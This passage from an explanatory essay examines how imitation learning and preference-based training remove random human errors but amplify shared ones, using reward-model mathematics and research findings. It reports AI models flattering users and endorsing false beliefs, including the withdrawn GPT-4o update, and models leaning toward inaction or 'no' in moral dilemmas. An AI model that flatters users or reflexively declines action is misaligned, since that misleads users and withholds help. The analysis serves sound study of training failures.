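In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this effect denoising and add two other ways a copy can beat its sources. They tested all three with simulated experts writing about fictional people and places, so that the models could not already know the facts.

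In the denoising test, each of 100 experts knew a random 20 percent of the facts and made random mistakes about the rest. A model trained on their writing answered more than 80 percent of questions correctly when it always gave its most likely answer. When it instead sampled its answers at a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to the experts' 20 percent.

Denoising requires the experts' errors to be uncorrelated. Abreu and colleagues accept that this is often unrealistic, because people who know little about a subject tend to share misconceptions about it. A copy may still do well through selection, which works if people write more about the subjects they know. For two experts a and b, their condition is:

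average over questions of [r(a) − r(b)] × [g(a) − g(b)] > 0

Here r is how well an expert answers a question, and g is the share of the training data on that question that comes from the expert. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 30 percent in the other's. If each writes 80 percent of the text on their own field, a model trained to copy their combined text is right 78 percent of the time in both fields, while each expert averages 60 percent across the two. The model doesn't need a low temperature to beat both experts, because they no longer contribute equally to every question.

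In the selection test, some experts knew only 1 percent of the facts. Models still reached nearly perfect accuracy when there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew. But the experts' mistakes appear to have been random again, so the test doesn't show whether selection can overcome a misconception that most non-experts share. If enough of those non-experts write about the subject, the misconception will still be the most common answer.

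The remaining route is generalisation, in which a model answers questions by combining facts that no single expert knew together. Models answered 34 percent of these questions correctly, compared with 20 percent for simple shortcuts. Their score rose to more than 60 percent when they wrote out the intermediate step. The experts in this test made no mistakes, so it shows how a model can add to what people know, but not how it can correct their errors.

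### When the most common answer is wrong

Suppose 40 percent of experts find the right move in a position, 45 percent fall for the same trap, and the other 15 percent are split evenly between three bad moves. The temperature rule then gives these results:

| Temperature | Right move | Trap | Other bad moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 55% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 24% | 76% | Almost 0% |
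| Near 0 | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Lowering the temperature a little helps because it removes the rare mistakes. But a copy that always gives the most common answer falls into the trap 100 percent of the time, up from 45 percent. This enlarged error appears without a reward model or any further training.

The same copy could still beat every expert on average. Suppose all the experts find the right move 60 percent of the time in ordinary positions, where their mistakes are scattered, and 40 percent of the time in positions with a trap. If one position in ten has a trap, the experts are right 58 percent of the time overall. The low-temperature copy is right 90 percent of the time, but wrong in every position with a trap. So a copy with a good average score can still repeat the experts' shared errors, which may matter a great deal if the traps are questions about safety.

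AI models share mistakes of this kind too. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, because the vote also counted weak and strong models equally.

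### Random labels and regular errors

Yudkowsky argued that a model trained on human ratings will learn the raters' regular errors. Some who are more optimistic about alignment reply that neural networks can learn from extremely bad data. Their main evidence is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), in which the best network recognised more than 90 percent of new handwritten digits after training on data with 100 random labels for every correct one.

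This works for the same reason that low-temperature sampling does. A random label is right one time in ten by chance, so the correct digit received about 10.9 percent of the labels and each wrong digit about 9.9 percent. Given enough examples, a network can detect that small difference. Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90 percent accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

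*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks can eventually reach the best possible accuracy if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of categories. With ten categories, the limit is 90 percent. But the proof covers only symmetric noise, in which every wrong label is equally likely, so the correct label is always the most common one below the limit.

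Human errors are rarely spread evenly across the wrong answers, so the more relevant experiment is one where Rolnick and colleagues made some wrong digits more common than others. Accuracy hardly changed until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the correct one. They did not test a wrong label that was more common than the correct one, but a network that learns the most common label would then learn the mistake.

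These results weaken Yudkowsky's argument when only a minority of raters make a given error, at least if a model only has to pick the best label. They don't weaken it when most raters are wrong in the same way. The disease problem is probably an example, because most people chose the sure program in one version and the gamble in the other.

Minority errors can also matter when developers use the model's probabilities rather than its top choice. If raters mislabel a 1 as a 7 a fifth of the time, the model learns to give "7" a probability of about 20 percent. Picking the top label hides this error, but a reward model's scores can still reflect it.

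### Whether a stronger model copies its supervisor's mistakes

The chess models learned only from their players' games. Large language models learn from a great deal of other text before developers train them on human judgments, and this earlier training might help them avoid the raters' mistakes.

At OpenAI, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this with a small model in the role of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on its labels. They compared the larger model, or student, with an identical model trained on correct labels:

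performance gap recovered = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy with correct labels − supervisor's accuracy)

A result of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and 1 means the supervisor's mistakes did no harm. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. Students recovered only roughly 10 percent when they had to predict which ChatGPT answers people would prefer, which is the task most like alignment training.

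The students did copy some mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have increased the share of the gap recovered by about 15 percentage points on language tasks, but finding that moment requires correct labels. But larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did. Some of this agreement is probably not copying, because the same questions can be hard for both models.

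Burns and colleagues then kept the number of wrong labels the same and changed which ones were wrong. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the mistakes were random, but hardly improved on them when the supervisor's mistakes were easy to reproduce. In the most extreme test, they wrote the supervisor's answer into every question, which made copying trivial, and the share of the gap that students recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002.

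They also tried rewarding students for being confident in their own predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. On language tasks with the weakest supervisor, this raised the typical share recovered from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent. It helped much less when the question included the supervisor's answer. Students then recovered only about 5 percent on average.

The results may overstate how well models would do with human supervisors. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human judgments, whereas their student models were poor at predicting a smaller model's mistakes. Language models also learn from human-written text, which contains many of the misconceptions that raters have.

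In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse the problem mathematically for simple linear students. A student inherits the part of its supervisors' error that it can represent and filters out the rest, much as Goldberg's formulas could not have learned a prejudice about handwriting. Supervisors' accuracy alone doesn't determine how good their student will be. In one example, two groups of supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other.

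Li and Cai also prove that developers can't always use unlabelled data, however much they have, to tell which supervisors will produce the better student. Disagreements between supervisors reveal how their errors differ but not what error they have in common. To find the shared error, developers need some correct labels or reliable knowledge of how the supervisors' errors arose.

Several theories try to explain why students beat their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists greater capacity, stronger penalties on complicated patterns, and stopping before the student absorbs the supervisor's errors. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) find that when data is plentiful, students correct wrong labels early in training but can get worse if training continues.

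Students may also fail to improve on a supervisor that relies on a misleading pattern. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies patterns that hold for most cases but fail for a minority group. Given enough labels, students always improved on the supervisor if the minority group made up the same share of the students' and the supervisor's training data. The more these shares differed, the smaller the gain. It helped to retrain students on the examples where they were most confident.

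A model can repeat people's mistakes even when it has the knowledge to avoid them. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied Maia-2, a chess model that predicts the moves of players at a given rating. They chose positions where it predicts a blunder for weak players and the best move for strong ones. Simple classifiers could detect chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the model's internal activity with about 96 percent accuracy, whichever rating it was imitating. Retraining only the final layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14.4 to 82.8 percent.

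This suggests that developers could sometimes correct a copied mistake without teaching the model anything new about the subject. But Maia-2 had also learned from strong players, and the retraining used the best moves as its targets. For questions that nobody answers well, there may be no strong experts to learn from and no known best answers to use as targets.

### Small errors in long tasks

Random errors are harder to dismiss in long tasks. A model that copies someone's actions may make a small mistake early and reach a situation the person never demonstrated. It is then more likely to make another mistake, and the errors don't average out within a single attempt.

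Suppose a copy makes a mistake on 0.1 percent of steps in a 100-step task. If each mistake spoils only one step, the copy loses 0.1 steps on average. If the first mistake spoils every later step, it loses about 5 on average. In general, for a mistake rate of ε over H steps, the average loss is εH in the first case and up to about εH²/2 in the second. Doubling the length of the task therefore roughly quadruples the loss in the second case.

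Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the problem can be less severe when a model is trained with log loss. This is the standard loss for language models, and it penalises a model for giving low probability to what the expert did. If the total reward for a task is capped and the model can represent the expert's behaviour, the number of demonstrations it needs doesn't have to grow with the length of the task. This guarantee is relative to the expert's performance, so a copy that meets it can still make all of the expert's mistakes.

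When each step of a task is rewarded separately, the number of demonstrations needed to copy an expert depends on the expert's consistency. If the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the number grows in proportion to the length of the task. If the expert's choices vary, it can grow with the square of the length unless mistakes are easy to recover from. This kind of inconsistency means that copying an expert takes more demonstrations, but it doesn't permanently limit how good the copy can be.

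Robots face a harder version of the problem because their movements vary continuously. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) cites a proof that errors can then grow exponentially with the length of the task, and that changing the learning procedure alone can't prevent this. Some changes do reduce the growth, and *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that predicting the demonstrator's actions from past states helps.

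Better demonstrations can help too. *RaC* (2025) attributes accumulating errors to demonstrations that show only smooth successes, and adds examples of people recovering from mistakes and correcting them. Demonstrators who sometimes make mistakes and recover may therefore be better teachers than those who never make any.

For language models, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) proves that good performance on single steps can't guarantee equally good performance on tasks of every length. Any guarantee depends on how well the training examples cover the situations the model reaches during the task.

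Small improvements in accuracy can still make a large difference. If any mistake ruins the task, a model that gets 99 percent of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right has an even chance of completing 693. Low-temperature sampling can provide some of this improvement by removing random slips. But if the most common human choice at any step is a mistake, the model will make that mistake on nearly every attempt.

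Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that language models are also more likely to make mistakes when their earlier errors are still in the text they are working from. Making the models larger did not solve this. Letting them reason before answering reduced the problem and allowed them to complete much longer tasks.

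## How reward models pass on cycles, noise and bias

A model that only copies people's answers can at worst repeat their most common mistake every time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback adds a reward model trained on people's choices. Random errors in those choices mostly bring its scores closer together, and options in a cycle get tied scores. But an error that raters share can grow until the trained model makes it far more often than they did.

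### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the reward model's scores for two answers, r(A) and r(B), into the probability that a rater picks A:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) ÷ [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

The prediction depends only on the gap between the scores. Equal scores predict an even split. If A leads by one point, raters are predicted to choose it 73 percent of the time, and if it leads by three points, 95 percent. Training fits the gap to the choices raters made. If they chose A 90 percent of the time, the best-fitting gap is ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.2 points.

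The formula therefore estimates how much better one answer is than another from how often raters disagree about which is better. If every rater always chose A, the best-fitting gap between the scores would be infinite, and developers would need an extra penalty on large scores to keep it finite. Some inconsistency is useful, as long as raters are less consistent when two answers are closer in quality.

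Now let each choice flip at random with probability f. If raters would otherwise choose A with probability p, they now choose it with probability:

½ + (1 − 2f)(p − ½)

In the small retest of AI comparisons described earlier, people repeated 68 percent of their choices, which is what a flip rate of 20 percent would produce. At that rate, a 90 percent preference for A looks like 74 percent, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 points to about 1.0. If 40 percent of choices flip, it shrinks to 0.3. But A stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the choices flip, so with enough data the reward model still learns the right order.

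This assumes that flips are equally common for every kind of comparison, which is doubtful. Suppose raters prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones 90 percent of the time and friendly answers to blunt ones 75 percent of the time. These preferences correspond to reward gaps of 2.2 and 1.1 points, so if the gaps add up, an accurate but blunt answer outscores a friendly but inaccurate one. If accuracy is hard to check and 40 percent of the verdicts on it flip, its gap falls to 0.3 and the friendly, inaccurate answer wins. The flips are equally likely in either direction, but because they are concentrated on accuracy, they have the same effect as a bias towards friendliness.

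### Cycles and the Borda count

If raters choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each, the formula requires the preferred answer in each pair to score ln 2, or about 0.69 points, higher than the other. These three gaps would add up to 2.08, but with fixed scores the differences A − B, B − C and C − A always add up to zero. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use this example in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* to show that no set of scores can fit all three comparisons. The best compromise gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

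Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a general rule that explains this tie. They study hidden context, which is anything that affects raters' choices but that the reward model doesn't see, such as who is rating or what day it is. Given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count:

Borda count of A = average, over all the answers, of the probability that raters choose A over that answer

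At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals that answer's average win rate in the data, which is its Borda count. Otherwise, raising or lowering the answer's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts put the answers in the same order. In the cycle, each answer wins two-thirds of the time against one rival and one-third against the other, so all three have the same count. Random flips move every count towards one half by the same proportion, so they don't change the order.

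The Borda count can fail to pick the answer that most raters like best. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three raters rank C first, A second and B third, and two rank A first, B second and C third. C beats each of the others by three votes to two, so its average win rate is 60 percent. A gets 40 percent against C but 100 percent against B, an average of 70 percent, so the reward model scores A highest. Without B in the data, C would win. C's supporters could also make C win by falsely ranking A last, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that reward learning gives raters this kind of incentive to misreport.

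Comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much it matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which is a small convenience for most users and a serious loss for the students who need it. If users instead gave numerical ratings that reflected how much each answer helped them, a model fitted by least squares would learn the average benefit.

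### How often cycles matter

Liu and colleagues prove that, leaving ties aside, scores can match the majority's choice on every pair if and only if those choices contain no cycle. The result holds for any way of turning choices into scores, because it requires only that the answer most people prefer in each pair gets the higher score. Scores can't match a cycle, because an answer in it would have to score higher than itself. Without a cycle, the majority's choices form a ranking, and each answer's score can be the number of answers ranked below it.

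Cycles within one person's preferences seem to be rare, and Liu and colleagues assume there are none, so every cycle they study is an instance of Condorcet's voting paradox. For three answers, they find that about 6 percent of the ways to divide people among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. They also prove that, with at least three raters, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows.

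That theorem is less alarming than it sounds, partly because it assumes that raters draw their rankings independently and at random, with limits on how strongly the draw can favour one answer over another. Under those assumptions, even a terrible answer keeps some fixed chance of beating an excellent one, whereas real raters would nearly all agree on many pairs. A cycle among mediocre answers also does no harm if another answer beats them all. Liu and colleagues prove that such a winner also becomes unlikely as the number of answers grows, but much more slowly. With three raters, its probability falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

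*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) offers another reason why training works well in practice despite these problems. Developers usually have only one person label each pair of answers. If one answer then wins all its recorded comparisons, the reward model ranks it first. Where several people label each pair, taking the majority vote before fitting the scores has the same effect, and would put C first in the example with five raters. But with one label per pair, each result depends on a single person, whose judgment may be unusual that day. Majority voting doesn't resolve the two-thirds cycle either, because each answer still wins once and loses once.

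A more capable reward model won't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess error into a part caused by treating different answers as the same and a part caused by contradictions between raters that no single score can fit. As a model distinguishes more answers, the first part shrinks, but the second can grow because more cycles become visible. On three datasets of real preferences, the total was often lowest for medium-sized representations. But this error measures how well the scores fit people's choices, and scores that fit contradictory choices better aren't always a better guide to what people want.

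### Nash training

Developers can avoid the problem of cycles by not using scores. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, a model estimates the probability that people prefer one answer to another. Two language models then play a game in which each tries to give answers that people prefer to the other's. Training looks for a Nash equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing its strategy:

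choose π to maximise the lowest value, over all rivals π′, of P(π preferred to π′)

Here π is a language model's policy, the probabilities with which it gives each answer. In the two-thirds cycle, the equilibrium is to give A, B and C a third of the time each, as in rock-paper-scissors. Any rival policy then wins exactly half the time. Liu and colleagues prove that the equilibrium mixes answers unless one answer beats every other by majority, in which case the model always gives that answer.

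Mixing answers seems reasonable when people disagree about taste or values, but less so when one person asks for advice twice and gets opposite recommendations. Nash training also does not correct errors that most raters share. If most raters prefer a flattering answer to every alternative, the equilibrium is to give that answer every time.

### Why a shared bias grows

Flattery is close to the best-studied example of such a bias, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's stated or implied belief even though it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. They start from the usual training objective:

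average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting model

KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the optimisation pressure. A larger β lets the trained model move further from the starting model to get higher scores.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any further gain. This means that r(y) − (1/β) ln[p_β(y) ÷ p₀(y)] must be the same for every answer y, where p₀ is the starting probability and p_β the trained one. Rearranging gives:

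p_β(y) = p₀(y) × exp(βr(y)) ÷ Z

Z is the average of exp(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight that grows exponentially with the answer's score.

Now let g be 1 for answers with some trait, such as flattery, and 0 for the rest. The trait's share after training is the average of g × exp(βr) under the starting model, divided by Z. Subtracting its original share leaves:

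change in the trait's share = Cov(g, exp(βr)) ÷ Z

So the trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the weight. This happens if answers with the trait tend to score higher, even if the raters don't like the trait for its own sake.

If 30 percent of the starting model's answers flatter the user, and flattery always scores one point more, the share after training is 0.3e^β ÷ (0.3e^β + 0.7):

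| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers that flatter |
|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 30% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 98% |

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a one-point advantage means raters choose the flattering answer 73 percent of the time when the two answers are otherwise equal. At β = 3, the model flatters more often than that, so it enlarges the raters' error. A weaker bias grows more slowly. If raters choose flattery only 55 percent of the time, the model gives the flattering answer 44 percent of the time at β = 3.

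How much sycophancy changes also depends on the starting model. If that model almost never agrees with a user's false belief, training has few such answers to amplify. Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy should grow least where the model already strongly favors the correct answer, whatever the user believes.

Under weak pressure, flattery becomes more common if flattering answers score higher on average than honest ones, and less common if they score lower. Under strong pressure, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose that honest answers all score 1, while 99 percent of flattering answers score 0 and the other 1 percent score 5. Flattering answers score lower on average, and at β = 1 their share falls slightly, from 30 to 28 percent. But at β = 2 it jumps to 93 percent, because the rare answers that score 5 outweigh all the others. A developer who checked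 only the average scores, or tested only under weak pressure, would expect flattery to decline.

Best-of-N selection raises scores without any further training. The model writes N answers, and the user sees the one with the highest score. For this method, Shapira and colleagues derive a similar formula:

change in the trait's share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. In the extreme case where every flattering answer outscores every honest one, the highest-scoring of four answers is flattering whenever any of them is, which happens 76 percent of the time.

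### Where the reward model's bias comes from

The training step only enlarges a bias that the scores already contain. To find when raters' choices cause this bias, Shapira and colleagues look at pairs in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. They average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer over all such pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters correctly, agreeing answers score higher on average exactly when the average log-odds are positive.

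Raters can prefer the agreeing answer in most of these pairs even though agreeing answers score lower on average. If raters prefer the agreeing answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds of preferring it are slightly negative. A few corrections that almost everyone prefers can therefore offset many slight preferences for agreement.

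In *BA-DPO* (2026), Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi tested how much training would amplify a bias among raters. They ended every answer with a signature whose first name suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 raters who, on the whole, favoured women's names and names common among Black Americans. By the numbers they report, this bias would decide roughly 70 percent of choices between otherwise equal answers. They trained the language model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which has the same objective as the method above but trains directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The share of answers signed with a favoured name rose from about 50 percent to between 96 and 99 percent.

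Ferrara and colleagues also prove that comparisons alone can't reveal a bias that every rater shares. If every rater's bias toward long answers were larger by some amount, and the true value of length were smaller by the same amount, the predicted choices would be the same. Developers can learn from the data that one rater likes long answers more than another does, but not how much of their shared preference is justified. As with Li and Cai's result about weak supervisors, more data of the same kind doesn't help, and developers need some judgments they know to be unbiased.

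Their correction gives each rater a separate bias term for any feature that developers name in advance. It removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift towards the favoured names. When they named only one of the two planted biases, the other remained. By default, the correction keeps the feature as common as it was in the starting model, so it also preserves any bias that model already had.

With real raters, who favoured long answers, DPO lengthened a small model's answers from 289 to 385 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, and the correction removed about half the increase. Nobody knows whether half was the right amount, because longer answers are sometimes better. An older correction that penalises length, used at its published strength, shortened answers to 138 tokens but raised the share with Markdown formatting, which the raters also liked, above its level under ordinary DPO.

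*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces similar biases in widely used reward models to features of their training data. Retraining the models on extra pairs of answers, with the one showing the unwanted feature marked as worse, made them better calibrated but only partly removed the biases.

### Sycophancy in real reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour answers that agree with the user. They took factual questions and added a user's mistake. In some, the user suggested a wrong answer but admitted to being unsure. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with the reward models.

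The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They scored corrections higher on most questions, but a developer who trained against them would still be rewarding agreement with a false belief on the others. The experiment doesn't show how much of this came from the raters, because it measured only the reward models' scores and the researchers had told the model which kind of answer to write.

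The researchers next tested whether these scores predict the effects of optimisation. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common where correction had. This is partly built in, because selection picks high-scoring answers. But they had sorted the questions using a different model's answers, so the scores did predict something new. The researchers also found that a model was more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

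### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such answers more common:

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ ÷ m₀), or zero if that is negative

Here m₁ is the average weight, exp(βr), of the agreeing answers, and m₀ is the average weight of the others. In the flattery example, the penalty is exactly one point, which cancels the advantage and keeps the share at 30 percent. The resulting policy is the closest to what ordinary training would have produced among all policies that meet this condition, so it should keep most of the other benefits. The penalty doesn't make the model less sycophantic than it was at the start.

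The penalty requires software that can detect agreement, as well as knowledge of which users hold false beliefs. Both are hard, because people often imply a belief without stating it, and a model can endorse it indirectly too. Training would also favour any flattery the software misses. If it missed half of the flattering answers, those would keep their one-point advantage, and at β = 3 flattery would still make up 82 percent of answers, compared with 90 percent without the penalty. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

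### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It says users sometimes favour more agreeable answers, which probably made the shift larger. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

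OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation measured sycophancy specifically, and OpenAI decided to trust the users' reaction. The trial had the same weakness as the training data. If people like being flattered, asking them whether they like the model won't reveal that it flatters too much.

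This is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the company changed several things at once, so the case can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed. It does fit a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that sycophancy should be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, since an independent rater may not share that person's misconception.

### Raters' taste for familiar text

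Sycophancy depends on what the user believes, but some biases apply to almost any request. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue that raters systematically favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They find this bias in existing preference datasets and conclude that it plays a central role in mode collapse, where a model gives much the same answer every time once it has had alignment training.

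The formula for reweighting answers shows how this could happen. Suppose that, among equally good answers, the score rises by α × ln p₀(y), so that the answers the starting model finds more probable score higher. Multiplying p₀ by exp(βα ln p₀) gives:

p_β(y) ∝ p₀(y)^(1 + αβ)

Training that raises every probability to a power above 1 has the same effect as low-temperature sampling. If a model gives one of two equally good answers 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, and αβ is 4, training changes the split to 88 and 12. As with the chess models, this removes rare mistakes but makes common misconceptions more common. Users also get less varied stories and lists of ideas.

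Raters' preference for familiar text is probably partly justified. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) notes that text a model rates as very improbable is often defective, so raters who avoid it may be responding to real faults. The paper also cites evidence that AI judges, like people, prefer text they can easily predict, so replacing people with AI judges may not remove the bias. The paper itself finds that alignment training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes which text it prefers as a judge, so the bias is less likely to grow each time developers use a newly trained model as the next judge.

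Zhang and colleagues suggest a remedy that needs no retraining. They ask the model for several possible answers and the probability of each.

### What comparisons leave out

Even raters with no noise, cycles or bias might not provide enough information. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, treat a language model as a set of strategies that it learned before alignment training. Further training only changes which strategy it uses for which request, and it can't recognise the ideal strategy for every request in advance. The following numbers, for a model that must use one strategy for three requests, have the same form as their example:

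| Strategy | Value on request 1 | Value on request 2 | Value on request 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Unusual | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The cautious strategy is best overall, but it doesn't come first on any request. The direct strategy wins four of its six comparisons and the cautious one wins three, so a reward model scores the direct strategy higher. Majority voting and Nash training would also select the direct strategy, because it beats each of the other strategies on two requests out of three.

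A better algorithm can't fix this if its only data are the comparisons. Every comparison would come out the same if the cautious strategy were worth 0.1 on each request instead of 0.9, but that strategy would then be the worst choice instead of the best.

Zhao and colleagues prove that a problem of this kind exists for every starting model and every training method, even with unlimited, perfectly accurate comparisons. In the worst case, the best achievable model outperforms the trained one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. Their theorem doesn't show how often such problems occur in practice.

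They suspect that reasoning is one of them. A model that rechecks its work wastes time on easy problems but avoids errors on hard ones. Zhao and colleagues collected pairs of correct answers to 50 questions, in which one answer included a check of its own reasoning and the other did not. They used an AI model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, as the rater, and it chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. That choice is sensible for any single pair, since both answers were correct, but training on many such choices would discourage rechecking, which helps on harder problems. The experiment would be more convincing with human raters.

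Noise in raters' choices could in principle reveal how much better one answer is than another, since the Bradley-Terry formula infers this from how often raters disagree. But Zhao and colleagues doubt that real noise follows the formula closely enough, and developers can't easily check. They prove that the problem remains under a slightly different pattern of noise, in which the probability that people choose an answer is proportional to its value.

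A more promising solution is to also ask for a few numerical scores. With m strategies, a number of scores proportional to (log m)² is enough to keep the loss within a constant factor. But the scores have to reflect real value, and the inconsistent ratings in PRISM show that developers can't assume they do.

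## Tests of whether language models inherit human inconsistencies

If the theory is right, training should remove much of people's random inconsistency but keep or enlarge the errors they share. Researchers can check this by giving language models the tasks psychologists use to test people. Some human biases are stronger in models, but models also have biases that people barely show.

### Moral dilemmas

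*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how a representative US sample of 285 people and four models, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, judged 22 cases. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), 13 of the cases were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow assisted suicide, and nine set self-interest against the common good, such as whether to save water in a drought.

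People tend to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. The models had a stronger omission bias than people and usually recommended inaction. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, when people were asked about helping others, they chose to help about half the time, whether or not it meant changing what they were doing. The models also chose to help about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it only required carrying on, as with staying in a hated job that benefits many people.

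In two further experiments, with 474 and 491 people, most of the models also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model might say no both when a user asks whether to leave a call to help a roommate and when the user asks whether to stay on the call. In everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, people's answers differed by 4.6 percentage points on average between the two wordings, while the gap for the four models ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points.

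Omission bias in language models is consistent with an exaggerated human error, but imitation alone can't easily explain their bias towards answering "no", since people barely show it. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the models it tested also leaned towards "no" on survey questions, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. People are better known for agreeing too readily in surveys.

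Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels on the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral views could not be upheld.

### Separating the judgment from the answer format

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3 models, on 20 moral dilemmas. Huang asked each model whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it. The bias measure amounts to:

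bias = share of "yes" to "approve?" + share of "yes" to "oppose?" − 1

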